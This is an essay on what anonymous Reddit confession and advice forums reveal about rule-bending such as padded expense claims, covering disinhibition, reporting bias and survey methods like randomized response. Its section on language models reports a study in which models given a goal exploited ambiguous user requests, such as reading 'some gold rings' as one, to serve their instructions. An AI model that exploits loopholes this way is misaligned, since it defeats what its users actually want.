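# Anonymous confessions and advice forums as a record of how people bend rules

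## What anonymous forums might show about rule-bending

On anonymous online confession boards and advice forums, people describe their own conduct to strangers without giving their real names. Some of them describe rule-bending, either breaking a rule in a minor way or following its wording while defeating its purpose. Social scientists usually study such conduct by asking people about it, but people who think they could be identified tend to leave out the discreditable parts. Forum posts are unprompted and anonymous, so they may be franker than survey answers. Posters may also exaggerate or make things up to please their readers.

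Take an employee who spends $62 on a client dinner and claims $80. That act can enter the written record in several ways.

A researcher might ask employees whether they pad their expenses. *Kick the Cat*, a study of call-centre staff and their supervisors, started from a 17-item scale of workplace deviance that included padding an expense account by up to 10% and by more than 10%. The researchers dropped both items as unsuited to call-centre work. They also thought the staff, who were closely monitored and sat in the same small space as their supervisors, were unlikely to admit any deviance if asked directly, so they turned to indirect questioning to reduce the problem. In *How leaders restrict employees’ deviance*, supervisors instead rated, from "never" to "always", how often their subordinates falsified a receipt to be reimbursed for more than they had spent. Supervisors have less reason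 than employees to make the employees look good, but they can rate only the padding they notice.

Companies that sell expense software survey workers directly, and their results differ widely. According to Bdaily's *UK employees stretching the truth with expenses claims* (2015), webexpenses found that 85% of UK workers admitted to a dodgy claim within the past year, and 5% to over-claiming every time. Another seller, Emburse, surveyed 2,000 workers in the US and UK in 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Report Suggests 40% of Workers Have Used AI to Make Fake Expense Receipts*, and 27% of the US employees admitted passing off personal purchases as business expenses because of their financial circumstances. The two figures measure different things, since a "dodgy" claim could be anything from a rounded-up taxi fare to a forged receipt, while Emburse's figure covers one kind of claim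 made for one reason. Both firms also stand to sell more software if employers believe that padding is common.

Text written for employers treats the dinner as an offence. *5 top tips to stop outrageous employee expense claims* (2019), from CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' professional body, calls false claims a form of "occupational fraud" and gives as examples exaggerated mileage, drinks disguised as dinner and an extra airfare added to a business trip. It cites a survey of more than 300 chief financial officers, 58% of whom reported an increase in inappropriate claims. The article focuses on prevention and presents employees mainly as people to catch.

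The last two versions are invented for comparison. A post on a confession board might read, "I've added about fifteen dollars to every client dinner for two years. My boss thinks I'm the honest one in the team." A post on a forum for people who hunt loopholes might read, "Meals under $25 don't need a receipt at my company. Every lunch I've claimed since March has been under $25, and I didn't eat most of them."

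Unlike the confessor's claims, the loophole hunter's comply with the receipt rule. *Loopholes* (Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues, 2021) describes exploiting a loophole as using the ambiguity of language to do what someone says but not what they want. Adults and children both expect this to have milder consequences than open non-compliance, according to earlier work summarised in *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023). If so, people may also be more willing to tell others about it.

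Social desirability bias is the tendency of people to report themselves as better behaved than they are. Krumpal notes in *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys* that respondents under-report undesirable activities and over-report desirable ones. The review *Sensitive questions in surveys* concludes that misreporting on sensitive topics is quite common and "largely situational", depending on the design of the survey and on whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report. The main reason to look at forums is that people might misreport less in a different situation.

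Anonymous forums might also lead people to overstate their misconduct. This can happen under inverted desirability, where admitting or boasting of misconduct earns approval. In WNYC's *Your Malicious Compliance Stories*, the radio host Brian Lehrer invited listeners to phone in with stories of obeying silly rules to the letter. He first called such a story a "true confession", then corrected himself and called it "a point of pride". One radio programme is weak evidence for a general tendency, but the mechanism is plausible. A survey respondent may hide a padded dinner expense to win approval, and a forum poster may invent one for the same reason, because their audiences approve of different things.

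### How the forums work

Many of the best-known forums are on Reddit, a discussion site founded in 2005 that averaged 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Reddit's Estimated Visits Fell 13% in October* (2026). The site is made up of subreddits, written r/name, which are topic forums that users create and run, each with its own rules and moderators. According to Reddit's *Content Policy*, a subreddit's culture comes explicitly from the rules its moderators enforce and implicitly from its members' votes and discussion. Users don't have to give their real names. In the same policy, Reddit asks users to respect "not just the letter of these rules, but the spirit as well", but one of its most popular forums, r/MaliciousCompliance, is for stories about people who follow the letter of a rule while defying its spirit.

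Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes affect how prominently the site displays them. Upvotes also earn the author karma, a running score on the account. Guo and Caine (2025) explain in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* that votes cannot remove a post; only the volunteer moderators and their automated tools do that. Even a popular story therefore has to follow the subreddit's rules to stay up.

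A throwaway account is one that a user makes for one or a few posts, so that nobody can link them to the user's usual name. Earlier research that Guo and Caine cite found that people use 96.3% of these accounts three times or fewer. Karma on such an account is worth little to its owner, which ought to weaken one motive for showing off, though the owner may still want attention. However, readers cannot check the story against anything else the author has written.

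Guo and Caine also compared removed and surviving content from 340 subreddits over three months of 2019, and found that posts and comments from throwaway accounts were more likely to break the rules and to be removed. Moderators had volunteered these subreddits for public logging, and the study's raters judged the topics of about 60% of them to be not at all sensitive, so the result may not apply to confession boards. If it does, researchers who collect posts after moderation are missing some of the anonymous material that interests them most.

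The forums differ in what they ask people to write and in what earns approval.

Confession boards invite people to post their own misdeeds or secrets. r/confessions has invited nasty secrets since December 2008. *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025) describes it as having three moderators, no rules and a tendency toward taboo subjects. Posters there get relief and an audience. The larger r/offmychest requires every comment to support the poster, so people who post there get sympathy.

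On r/AmItheAsshole, the largest moral-judgment forum, people describe their own conduct and ask strangers whether they were wrong. Commenters give verdicts, and after 18 hours a bot tallies the comments and gives the post one of five labels: the poster was at fault, the other party was, everyone was, no one was, or the story needs more information. The commenter with the most upvoted verdict earns a point towards a joke title. This rewards commenters for agreeing with the crowd, while posters who want a favourable verdict have a motive to tell the story in a way that flatters them. Plain advice forums, such as r/relationship_advice and r/legaladvice, give people some reason to be accurate, since someone who wants usable advice about a padded claim needs to get the facts right.

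Malicious compliance is obeying an instruction to the letter to defeat or expose it. Readers of the forum of that name, and of forums for workplace stories, reward stories with a good reversal. WNYC retells one in which a product manager had her camera off during an online meeting because she was using a breast pump. When the meeting's leader insisted that all cameras be on, she switched hers on with the top of the pump in view, then unmuted to thank everyone for their patience. Her company then stopped requiring cameras.

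On system-gaming forums, people trade accounts of exploiting the rules of an employer, firm, platform or authority. Readers want a working method they can repeat. They would take the invented post about $25 lunches as instructions, while readers of a workplace-story forum would take it as a joke.

### How the advice subreddits grew

Reagle reconstructed the history of the advice subreddits from archived posts and interviews with founders and moderators. Reddit let users open their own forums in January 2008, and r/AskReddit appeared within days for general questions. Some of its users soon tired of relationship problems, so a high-school student, Ryan Lester, created r/relationship_advice for those posts. r/AmItheAsshole began in 2013 with a dispute over an office thermostat. Its founder, the photographer Marc Beaulac, had to wear a suit to work. When a colleague in beach clothes complained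 of the cold, he told her to wear a sweater. Before starting the forum, he had tried several times to ask about the dispute on r/AskReddit, but its moderators kept rejecting the question.

Beaulac's own forum later banned stories about romance, sex, health, revenge and violence, and he opened r/AmItheButtface for some of the excluded stories. The rules at r/offmychest similarly prompted the more lenient r/TrueOffMyChest. These decisions partly determine where a story appears and whether it appears at all.

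| Subreddit | Opened | Members, 2024 | What people post |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/relationships | July 2008 | 3.5 million | Relationship problems |
| r/confessions | December 2008 | over 1 million | Secrets and misdeeds |
| r/relationship_advice | June 2009 | 11.9 million | Relationship problems |
| r/offmychest | October 2009 | over 3 million | Things they cannot tell people they know |
| r/legaladvice | October 2009 | 2.6 million | Legal questions |
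| r/amiwrong | April 2011 | 421,000 | Conduct for others to judge |
| r/AmItheAsshole | June 2013 | 15.5 million | Conflicts for others to judge |
| r/TrueOffMyChest | 2013 | over 2 million | As r/offmychest, with looser rules |
| r/BestofRedditorUpdates | January 2020 | 1.6 million | Compilations of other people's stories |

These numbers are Reagle's rough figures, and elsewhere he puts r/relationship_advice at about fourteen million. They count subscribers, most of whom may never have posted or even come back. Nobody can update them on the same basis, because Reddit replaced public member counts with figures for visitors and contributions in September 2025. Tubefilter (2025) reported that Reddit made the change because subscriptions often reflected a forum's age more than its current activity. In Reddit's list of its most visited subreddits for November 2025, available in a repost of its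 *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* (2025), r/AmIOverreacting is ninth with 6.5 million weekly visitors. r/AmItheAsshole does not appear, though Reddit had named it its most-viewed community in 2022. Views and visitors are different measures, so this does not prove a decline, but the 2024 ranking is probably a poor guide to where people read such stories now.

Podcasts, blogs and video channels also retell the posts to people outside the site. One TikTok channel, which uses a machine voice, has 3.5 million followers. Someone who posts to r/AmItheAsshole may be writing for those audiences as well as for the commenters.

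### Three meanings of "more candid"

Saying that forum accounts are more candid than other text could mean that individual accounts are truer, that the mix of acts they describe is closer to what people actually do, or that the reasons people give are closer to their real ones. Any of these could be true without the others.

Candour, in the strict sense, is the truthfulness of a single account. If every confession of expense padding on r/confessions were completely accurate, a reader would know what those posters did but not what employees in general do.

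That second matter is representativeness, or how closely the mix of acts in the text matches the mix of acts people commit. Someone who claimed expenses for a conference that never took place is more likely to post about it than someone who once added $4 to a taxi fare. What appears on a forum therefore depends on how often people do each thing, how often they then write about it, and who uses the forum. Reagle cites estimates that about 64% of Reddit's users are men and that 97% of its posts and comments are in English. A made-up post about a padded lunch claim, on the other hand, may be false in every detail and still typical of what people do.

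An employee who truthfully describes padding an expense claim may still choose a reason to suit the readers. On a moral-judgment forum the reason might be unpaid overtime, and on a loophole forum the pleasure of beating the policy, when the employee actually needed money for rent. A typical Reddit post runs to about four hundred words, by Reagle's estimate, which leaves more room for circumstances and second thoughts than a questionnaire's five-point scale. But a longer explanation isn't necessarily truer, and it is hard to check. A receipt can confirm or refute a single account, and an audit can give some idea of the mix across many claims, but no document records why someone padded a claim, and the person may not be sure.

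### Why the question matters for language models

A language model is a computer program that learns from written text. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. A web corpus is a large collection of web text that developers assemble for pretraining.

During pretraining, a model therefore encounters padded expense claims only in the ways people have written about them, and only as often. If nearly all of that text were policy manuals and fraud warnings, the model might come to treat padding as a rare crime. If much of it came from loophole forums, the model might treat padding as a common and rather witty habit. Either kind of text could shape what the model treats as normal, though how much depends on the forums' share of the corpus and on later training.

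Forum text is plentiful, and developers pay for it. Reddit held over 23 billion posts and comments in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Reddit reaches 116 million daily users with 585m revenue in Q3*. Around the time of its stock-market listing in March 2024, Reddit had data-licensing deals worth $203 million over two to three years, including $60 million from Google, according to Reagle. Tubefilter reports that Reddit also sells data to OpenAI for training. Reddit's revenue outside advertising, which includes data sales, was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Boursorama's *Reddit plonge de 17 % sur fond d'érosion de son audience*.

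Models can already exploit loopholes. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gave models a goal, then an ambiguous user request that conflicted with it. In one example, an agent is instructed to keep as many of its gold rings as it can, and a user asks for "some gold rings". The user almost certainly wants more than one, but the agent can read "some" as one and keep the rest. Models given such competing goals did choose the reading that served their instructions. However, the experiment supplied the conflicting goal, and it offers little evidence about where the skill came from. Bridgers and colleagues point out that loopholes are familiar from fables, law and everyday life, so a model could have encountered them in many places besides r/MaliciousCompliance.

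The three meanings of candour also carry different risks for a model. An invented but typical story about a padded lunch claim may do little to distort what the model learns about how people behave. A true story about a spectacular fraud could distort it more, if podcasts and compilations repeat the story so often that it outweighs the many minor cases nobody wrote about. Where posters have adjusted their reasons to suit their audience, the model learns to explain rule-bending with the reasons readers approved of.

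## Why anonymity changes what people write, and who writes

An employee who admits under their own name to padding expense claims risks a reprimand, dismissal and the disapproval of people they know. An anonymous admission carries much less risk, which is the main reason to expect anonymous writers to be franker.

Anonymity also makes lying less risky. If an employee posted an invented fraud under their own name, their employer might punish them as though it were real, and colleagues might point out that it never happened. An anonymous poster has neither worry, so anonymity reduces the risk of making a false admission at least as much as the risk of making a true one. More admissions could therefore mean more honesty, more invention or both. Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) raise this objection to anonymous questionnaires in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*.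 Such questionnaires yield more reports of socially inappropriate behaviour, but researchers have often taken the extra reports as a sign of honesty without showing that they were accurate.

Even if anonymity made every poster honest, they would still write about acts that make a good story or that they feel guilty about, rather than dull ones.

### The online disinhibition effect

People say and do things online that they would not face to face, which psychologists call the online disinhibition effect. Suler (2004), in *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, describes a benign form, in which people share secrets and fears or show unusual kindness, and a toxic form, which includes insults and threats. He adds that the two are not always easy to tell apart, partly because one online group may welcome behaviour that another considers asocial.

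Suler gives six causes. People can hide who they are, so they can keep what they do online separate from the rest of their lives. Writers and readers can't see each other, so writers don't have to watch a reader frown or look bored, which helps even when they know each other's names. Replies may take hours or days, so a writer can post something painful and leave before anyone reacts. Signs of rank, such as clothes and offices, are missing, so people are less afraid of authority. Readers may hear other people's messages as voices in their own heads, which makes writing back feel like talking to themselves. Finally, some people treat their online life as a game with its own rules, played by a character they have made up.

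These causes don't all make people more truthful. Not having to face an immediate reply might help a nervous employee admit to padding a claim, but someone who treats a forum as a game might make up a fraud and post it without thinking of it as a lie. Suler counts both as disinhibition.

He also rejects the idea that disinhibited people reveal a "true self". On his account, a man who restrains his anger in person and vents it online shows two sides of himself, neither truer than the other. Similarly, an employee could feel guilty at work about padding claims and proud of it on a loophole forum, without the pride being any more real than the guilt. This argument applies only to feelings and motives, not to whether the employee padded the claims.

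According to AURA Lab's *Online Disinhibition Effect*, a university reference page, Suler relied on observations of chat rooms, email and online communities, not a controlled experiment. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012) later tested three of the suspected causes separately in *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*, though they studied hostile behaviour. Forum posters are usually anonymous, out of sight and writing to people who will answer later. Because these conditions occur together, anonymity may be only part of the reason if posters are franker than people in an interview.

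Ma, Hancock and Naaman (2016), in *Anonymity, Intimacy and Self-Disclosure in Social Media*, ran an experiment closer to confession. They showed each participant a mock-up of an imaginary app. Posts were either anonymous or carried the writer's real name and photo, and the readers were either the participant's friends and contacts or people within a mile. Participants rated how comfortable they would be posting about 36 topics, from favourite foods to unpaid bills, on a scale coded from 0 to 3, and rated how intimate each topic was from 1 to 7. The analysis covered 269 people.

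In the simplest model, anonymity raised comfort by 0.37 points and each extra point of intimacy lowered it by 0.30, so anonymity offset a little over one point of intimacy. Its effect was about the same at every level of intimacy, so people remained much less willing to discuss their debts than their favourite foods. The researchers had predicted that intimacy would stop mattering when people wrote anonymously to those nearby, but it still mattered, and they concluded that "there is always inhibition".

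Anonymity helped more with unflattering topics. Among people writing for nearby readers about moderately intimate topics, the gap in comfort between positive and negative topics was 0.37 points with real names and 0.18 without. Anonymous participants were still more comfortable with positive topics, although the researchers had expected them to prefer negative ones because unburdening oneself brings relief.

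These results support a modest version of the theory, in which anonymity reduces people's reluctance to write discreditable things but doesn't remove it. They are indirect evidence about rule-bending, because the participants posted nothing and none of the 36 topics was about breaking a rule.

### Who looks for anonymity

Anonymity may also change who writes, because anonymous forums attract people who want to hide their names, and these people may differ from everyone else.

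Wanting anonymity is not unusual. In *The Quest for Anonymity Online* (2013), Rainie, Kiesler and colleagues reported that 59% of US adults thought people should be able to use the internet completely anonymously. *Why do people seek anonymity on the internet?* (2013) draws on interviews with 44 people from four continents who had sought it, and found that their experiences and reasons varied widely.

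In *Why Do People Sometimes Wear an Anonymous Mask?*, Nitschinsk, Tobin and colleagues (2023) developed a questionnaire to measure people's motives for seeking anonymity and found two. Self-expression included disclosing thoughts and trying out new ways of presenting oneself, while toxicity included upsetting people and escaping the consequences. People agreed more with the self-expression items, which averaged 3.18 out of 5 in the third study, compared with 2.11 for the toxicity items.

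The questionnaire items for the self-expression motive include both "I feel like I can express my true self when I am anonymous" and "I feel like I can be somebody else when I am anonymous". People who agreed with one tended to agree with the other, so the researchers treated them as signs of a single motive. A strong wish for self-expression could therefore lead a person to confess, role-play or do both.

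The third study, of 321 people, compared the motives with personality. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity and fairness, correlated at −0.28 with the self-expression motive and −0.44 with the toxicity motive. The more strongly people held either motive, the less authentically they reported presenting themselves online, with correlations of −0.40 and −0.46 respectively. Both motives correlated at 0.47 with Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends.

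These people may have bent more rules than average and so have more true stories to tell, but they may also be more willing to make stories up. The correlations fit both possibilities, so they can't show whether the average anonymous confession is more or less truthful than a signed one. They do suggest that anonymous writers are a poor sample of the public. In a seven-day diary study of 325 students, Nitschinsk and colleagues found that those with stronger motives for anonymity spent more time online anonymously but not more time online under their own names.

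These findings rely on what people said about themselves, and none of the studies selected participants for posting on a confession board. The personality differences on those boards could be larger or smaller.

### Image management without a name

Anonymous writers may still care what readers think, may doubt that their names will stay hidden, and may still want to think well of themselves.

Anonymity is a matter of degree. Nitschinsk and colleagues distinguish technical anonymity, where nobody can identify the person, from social anonymity, where the person feels unidentifiable because the usual cues are missing. Their examples are the message board 4chan for the first and pseudonyms on Reddit for the second. Shelton et al. (2015) similarly describe Reddit users as having "relative anonymity". Reddit users may spend years building a reputation under an invented name, which gives them a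 reason to protect that name.

Sue Gardner, who formerly ran the Wikimedia Foundation, thought she saw distrust in posts on Secret, an app for writing anonymously to friends and people nearby. In *Why I'm in favour of online anonymity* (2014), she wrote that its users seemed to be protecting themselves in case a data breach, a new privacy policy or a sale of the company exposed them. This is one reader's impression, but the worry is reasonable. Ma and colleagues note that friends may identify the author of an anonymous post from its content. An employee who describes a client dinner in detail could be recognisable to anyone who was there. To prevent this, they might change the city, the client and the amount, so that a true confession would contain false details.

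*Size of LGBT Population and Magnitude of Anti-Gay Sentiment*, by Coffman, Coffman and Ericson, found that people substantially under-reported both LGBT identity and anti-gay feeling even under anonymous and very private conditions. One possible explanation is that people didn't trust the anonymity. Another is that some people don't want to admit these things to themselves.

If the second explanation is right, forum posts and survey answers would mislead researchers in different ways. A survey respondent who can't face stealing from their employer has to give an answer, and will probably say no. The same person doesn't post on a forum, because nobody there has asked them the question. Those who do post may protect their self-image through the details, by calling the money compensation for unpaid overtime or by mentioning that everyone in the office does it. Researchers who collect forum posts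 would see few flat denials and many excuses, and could easily mistake this for candour.

### Weakened and inverted desirability

Writers who expect disapproval feel less pressure to look good when they think nobody can identify them. This effect is weakened desirability. When readers admire the act, writers feel pressure to look bad instead, which is inverted desirability. Both can produce the same rise in admissions, but the first still biases reports toward understating the act, while the second biases them toward exaggerating it.

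The hypothetical answers below show what the employee who claimed $80 for a $62 client dinner might say if someone asked how much they had added.

| Setting | Attitude of the readers | Likely answer (the truth is $18) |
|---|---|---|
| Survey that asks for a name | Disapprove, and know who is answering | $0 |
| Weakened desirability | Disapprove, but don't know who is answering | Between $0 and $18 |
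| Inverted desirability | Admire the trick | $18 or more |

As desirability weakens, the employee has less reason to understate the sum, but still no reason to claim more than the true $18. An admiring audience gives them a reason to exaggerate, and gives people who have never padded a claim a reason to say they have. A researcher can therefore treat the number of admissions as a rough minimum under weakened desirability, apart from jokes and mistakes, but under inverted desirability the true number could be higher or lower.

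On a forum that celebrates beating the system, anonymity might increase the pressure on newcomers to have beaten it. Psychologists once thought that anonymous people in crowds lost their sense of identity and behaved impulsively. According to the later SIDE model, which Nitschinsk and colleagues summarise, anonymous people identify more with the group they are in and follow its norms more closely. This is compatible with disinhibition if people online drop the norms of their office and adopt those of the forum.

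That is an extension of the model. Neither Nitschinsk and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested whether people exaggerate misconduct for readers who admire it, and the pressure to do so may not be strong. Nitschinsk and colleagues found that, once they accounted for other dark traits, narcissistic people were slightly less drawn to anonymous self-expression. They suggest that such people gain little from praise that can't improve their reputation.

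### From acts to posts

A simple formula gives the mix of posts on a forum. For any act i:

share of posts about act i = (N_i p_i + F_i) / Σ_j (N_j p_j + F_j)

N is the number of people who did the act, the posting rate p is the share of them who post about it, and F is the number of invented posts. The numerator is the number of posts about act i, true and invented, and the denominator is the sum of that number over all acts.

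Suppose 30,000 employees have each added a few dollars to one expense claim, and 300 have each claimed for one trip they never took. These numbers, like the posting rates below, are made up.

| | Minor padding | Imaginary trip |
|---|---|---|
| People who did it (N) | 30,000 | 300 |
| Posting rate (p) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| True posts (N × p) | 3 | 3 |
| Invented posts (F) | 0 | 2 |
| All posts | 3 | 5 |

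Imaginary trips are about 1% of the acts but five of the eight posts, or 62.5%. Most of this distortion would remain if every poster were honest. Without the two invented posts, imaginary trips would still make up half of the record.

Collecting more posts doesn't make the mix more realistic. If ten times as many people posted about each act, and the inventors wrote ten times as many posts, the forum would have 80 posts and 62.5% of them would still be about imaginary trips. Invented posts can even make the mix more realistic. If the two inventors had written about padded taxi fares instead, the share of posts about imaginary trips would have fallen to 37.5%, which is closer to the true 1%.

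The example overstates how much the forum records, because it assumes that each person committed only one act. Someone who has padded the expense claim for every client dinner for two years might have done it a hundred times and written one post. If frequent offenders mostly commit minor acts, a count of posts will miss even more of the minor acts than the example suggests.

Anonymity could also widen the gap between the posting rates for serious and minor acts. Someone who claimed expenses for an invented trip has more to lose from a signed confession than someone who rounded up a taxi fare, and so gains more from hiding their name. If anonymity raises the posting rate most for serious acts, it could make individual accounts more candid but the whole collection less representative.

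The posting rates in the example are guesses, but there is good evidence that people write about some things far more readily than others. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In roughly a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time".

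Their figures for accidents allow a rough comparison with actual crash counts. In 2006 the United States had 83 plane crashes, about 101,000 motorcycle crashes and 4.3 million car crashes. That works out to about 7,300 mentions in the web text for each plane crash, fewer than three for each motorcycle crash and 0.4 for each car crash. These are not true posting rates, because the text wasn't limited to American crashes or to that year, and one crash can produce thousands of mentions. Still, plane crashes got about 18,000 times as many mentions per crash as car crashes, a much larger gap than the hundredfold one in the expenses example.

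Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people leave out what readers already expect, as well as unusual facts too trivial to matter. Most minor rule-bending is expected, trivial or both. In preliminary work, Ma and colleagues likewise found that people kept some things to themselves because they thought nobody would be interested. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that training early language models such as GPT-2 on text with these omissions led them to overestimate how often very rare acts occur.

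Reporting bias also varies by genre, according to Gordon and Van Durme, so posting rates should differ between forums. A small trick with meal receipts is worth posting on a loophole forum. If 1 in 1,000 people who padded a claim posted about it there, the example would have 30 posts about minor padding, and the five posts about imaginary trips would be only 14% of the total. A loophole forum might then give a more realistic picture than a confession board of how common minor rule-bending is, even if its members boast more.

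### What to look for in the evidence

Researchers can't work out from posts alone how many people broke a rule, because they don't know what share of rule-breakers post or how many posts are invented. Even with an accurate outside count of rule-breakers, they could get the posting rate wrong. If exactly 300 people had claimed for imaginary trips and researchers found five posts about them, the posting rate would appear to be 1 in 60. If two of those posts were invented, the true rate would be 1 in 100. To correct the error, researchers would have to know which posts were invented.

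The theory does make predictions that evidence could contradict:

- People should admit to more misconduct when they have more privacy. If they don't, fear of identification isn't what holds them back.
- Some of the extra admissions should be false positives, meaning admissions of things the person did not do. Comparing answers with records would reveal them.
- Anonymous posters should still make excuses, especially when they ask strangers to judge them. If excuses are no rarer in anonymous accounts than in signed ones, anonymity has done little for the honesty of the reasons people give.
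- People should describe similar acts apologetically on a moral-judgment forum and proudly on a system-gaming forum. The best test would follow the same person across both, because different forums may simply attract different people.
- Posts on confession boards should describe more serious and unusual acts than audits or direct observation do, even where most posters are truthful. If the mix turned out to be about the same, posting rates would have to be much more even than the crash figures suggest, or invented posts about minor acts would have to be making up the difference.

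## Survey experiments on admitting to misconduct

Survey researchers can test two of these predictions under controlled conditions. They test whether privacy raises admissions by asking similar people the same questions in more and less private ways. Most studies don't test whether the extra admissions are true, which is much harder because researchers also need to know what each person did.

### Removing the interviewer

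One way to give people more privacy is to remove the human interviewer. Schober, Conrad and colleagues randomly assigned 634 iPhone users to answer 32 questions by voice or text message, with either a human interviewer or an automated system (*Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, 2015). Fifteen of the questions could have embarrassing answers, on subjects such as drinking, smoking and sexual partners.

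People gave embarrassing answers more often by text than by voice, and more often to the automated system than to a human. Among those who texted, 46.4% said they had been smokers at some time, compared with 36.6% of those who spoke, and 25.4% said they exercised less than once a week, compared with 12.9%. Texting affected answers about smoking, exercise, television and number of sexual partners, while the automated system affected answers about drinking, religious attendance and newspaper reading.

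The texters may have been thinking harder as well as answering more frankly. They rounded fewer numbers, and about 16 seconds typically passed between messages, compared with 4 seconds between turns in the voice interviews. The automated system had no effect on rounding, so its effect on disclosure is better evidence that people hold back from a human listener. Schober and colleagues had no records of how much anyone smoked or exercised. They thought it reasonable to assume the less flattering answers were more accurate, but acknowledged that they couldn't be sure.

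Burkill, Copas and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Web to Collect Data on Sensitive Behaviours*, followed up 527 participants in Britain's third National Survey of Sexual Attitudes and Lifestyles. The participants had first answered with an interviewer in the room, typing the most sensitive answers into a laptop themselves. One to two months later, they answered identically worded questions on the web.

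Roughly nine in ten answers were the same in the interview and on the web. (The figure is over 90% in the paper's text and 89.1% for men in its table.) Answers shifted systematically between the two (a mode effect) on 9 of 31 questions for men and 12 for women. Most of these shifts were towards more sensitive answers on the web, where women, for example, reported more illegal drug use and more lifetime partners. Overall, however, the shifts nearly cancelled out. According to the table, 5.9% of men's answers were more sensitive on the web and 5.0% in the interview.

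On some questions, men admitted to less when they had more privacy. In the interview, 20.9% of men said they had first had sex before 16, compared with 17.4% on the web, while more women reported this on the web than in the interview. Burkill and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that men exaggerate their sexual experience and women play it down. The men's answers resemble inverted desirability, and if some men were boasting to the interviewer, the web figure is more accurate.

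The web survey always came second, so some answers may have changed because people's lives had changed. Only 21.6% of those invited completed it. Answering on a laptop the first time had also given people some privacy, which may be why the web survey added so little.

*Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes* (Phoo, Lobo and colleagues, 2022) reviews 21 papers on sexual behaviour surveys, mostly from Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. In ACASI, a computer plays recorded questions and respondents enter their own answers. People reported forced sex more often to the computer than to a face-to-face interviewer in all eight comparisons, and multiple partners more often in 10 of 14. Reported condom use was higher on the computer in seven comparisons, lower in seven and the same in two. In one Indian study, college students reported multiple partners more often to the computer, but young men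 living in slums did not.

Three of the studies checked people's answers against biological tests. For example, a test for traces of semen can contradict a woman's statement that she has not had sex in the past two days. Three of the five comparisons showed no significant difference between answers given to a computer and answers given to an interviewer. In the fourth, the computer answers conflicted with the tests more often, and in the fifth the interview answers did, though only marginally. The tests detect false denials much better than false admissions, but they give little sign that people lied less to the computer.

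Phoo and colleagues also summarise a meta-analysis of 48 studies, mostly American and European, by Gnambs and Kaspar (2015). It found that people disclosed more on computers, especially about highly sensitive behaviour. Phoo and colleagues write in one place that computers were compared with paper questionnaires and in another that they were compared with interviewers. The meta-analysis's title, *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, suggests paper. If so, something other than the interviewer's absence increased disclosure, perhaps that a typed answer disappears from the screen.

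An experiment by Kreuter and colleagues, described in Höglinger and Jann's *More is not always better*, provides better evidence that privacy produces true admissions. University alumni answered questions about poor academic performance on the telephone with a live interviewer, through an automated voice system or on the web, and the researchers checked their answers against the university's records. False denials were most common with the interviewer but remained common in the other two conditions, so people were still protecting themselves when no interviewer was involved.

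### Randomized response

Even without an interviewer, respondents may worry that somebody will read their answers. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed randomized response, a method that adds chance to each person's answer so that researchers can estimate how many people broke a rule without learning who did.

Suppose a company wants to know how many employees have padded an expense claim. Each employee secretly rolls a die. Those who roll 3 to 6 respond to the statement "I have padded a claim", and those who roll 1 or 2 respond to "I have never padded a claim". They say only "true" or "false", and never reveal which statement they answered.

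Now suppose that 180 of 900 employees have padded a claim, and that everyone follows the instructions:

- Of the 180 who padded, two thirds get the first statement and say "true", which makes 120.
- Of the 720 who did not, one third get the second statement and also say "true", which makes 240.
- The company therefore counts 360 "true" answers, or 40%.

To get back to the number who padded, let π be the share of employees who did it, p the chance of getting the incriminating statement, and λ the share who say "true". Then

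λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

With p = 2/3 and 40% of the 900 employees answering "true" (λ = 0.4), the share who had padded a claim (π) is 0.2, or 180 employees. Only a third of those who said "true" had padded a claim, so answering "true" does not incriminate anyone.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. In this example, the company would need 13.5 times as many employees to get an estimate as precise as one from honest answers to a direct question. The method is therefore worth using only if people would otherwise lie, and only if they understand it.

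Later versions of randomized response are simpler or less threatening. Van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues used two in *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning*. In the forced-response version, people roll two dice. They must say "yes" if the total is 2, 3 or 4, must say "no" if it is 11 or 12, and answer truthfully otherwise. In Kuk's version, people name a colour instead of saying "yes" or "no". They draw a card from each of two stacks, one with 80% red cards and the other with 20%. Those whose true answer is "yes" name the colour of the card from the first stack, and the rest name the colour of the card from the second.

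### The crosswise model

In the crosswise model, proposed in 2008, respondents read a sensitive question together with a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in January or February. They then say only whether their two answers are the same (both yes or both no) or different. The method requires no dice or cards.

If about one mother in six has a birthday in those months, the same 900 employees would answer as follows:

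- Of the 180 who padded, 30 have a mother born in January or February, so they answer yes to both questions and say "same".
- Of the 720 who did not, 600 have a mother born in another month, so they answer no to both questions and also say "same".
- The total is 630, or 70%.

Here p is the share of people whose answer to the harmless question is yes, and λ is the share who say "same". The estimator is

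π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

With p = 1/6 and λ = 0.7, this again gives 0.2.

One advantage of the crosswise model is that someone who wants to look innocent can't easily tell whether to say "same" or "different". In the forced-response version, a suspicious respondent can say "no" whatever the dice show.

However, the estimate depends on people following the instructions. If none of the 900 employees has ever padded a claim but 90 of them click at random, the other 810 give 675 "same" answers and the random clickers give 45, for a total of 720, or 80%. The formula then gives an estimate of 5% for the share who have padded a claim. When nobody has committed the misconduct, the false estimate is half the share of people who click at random.

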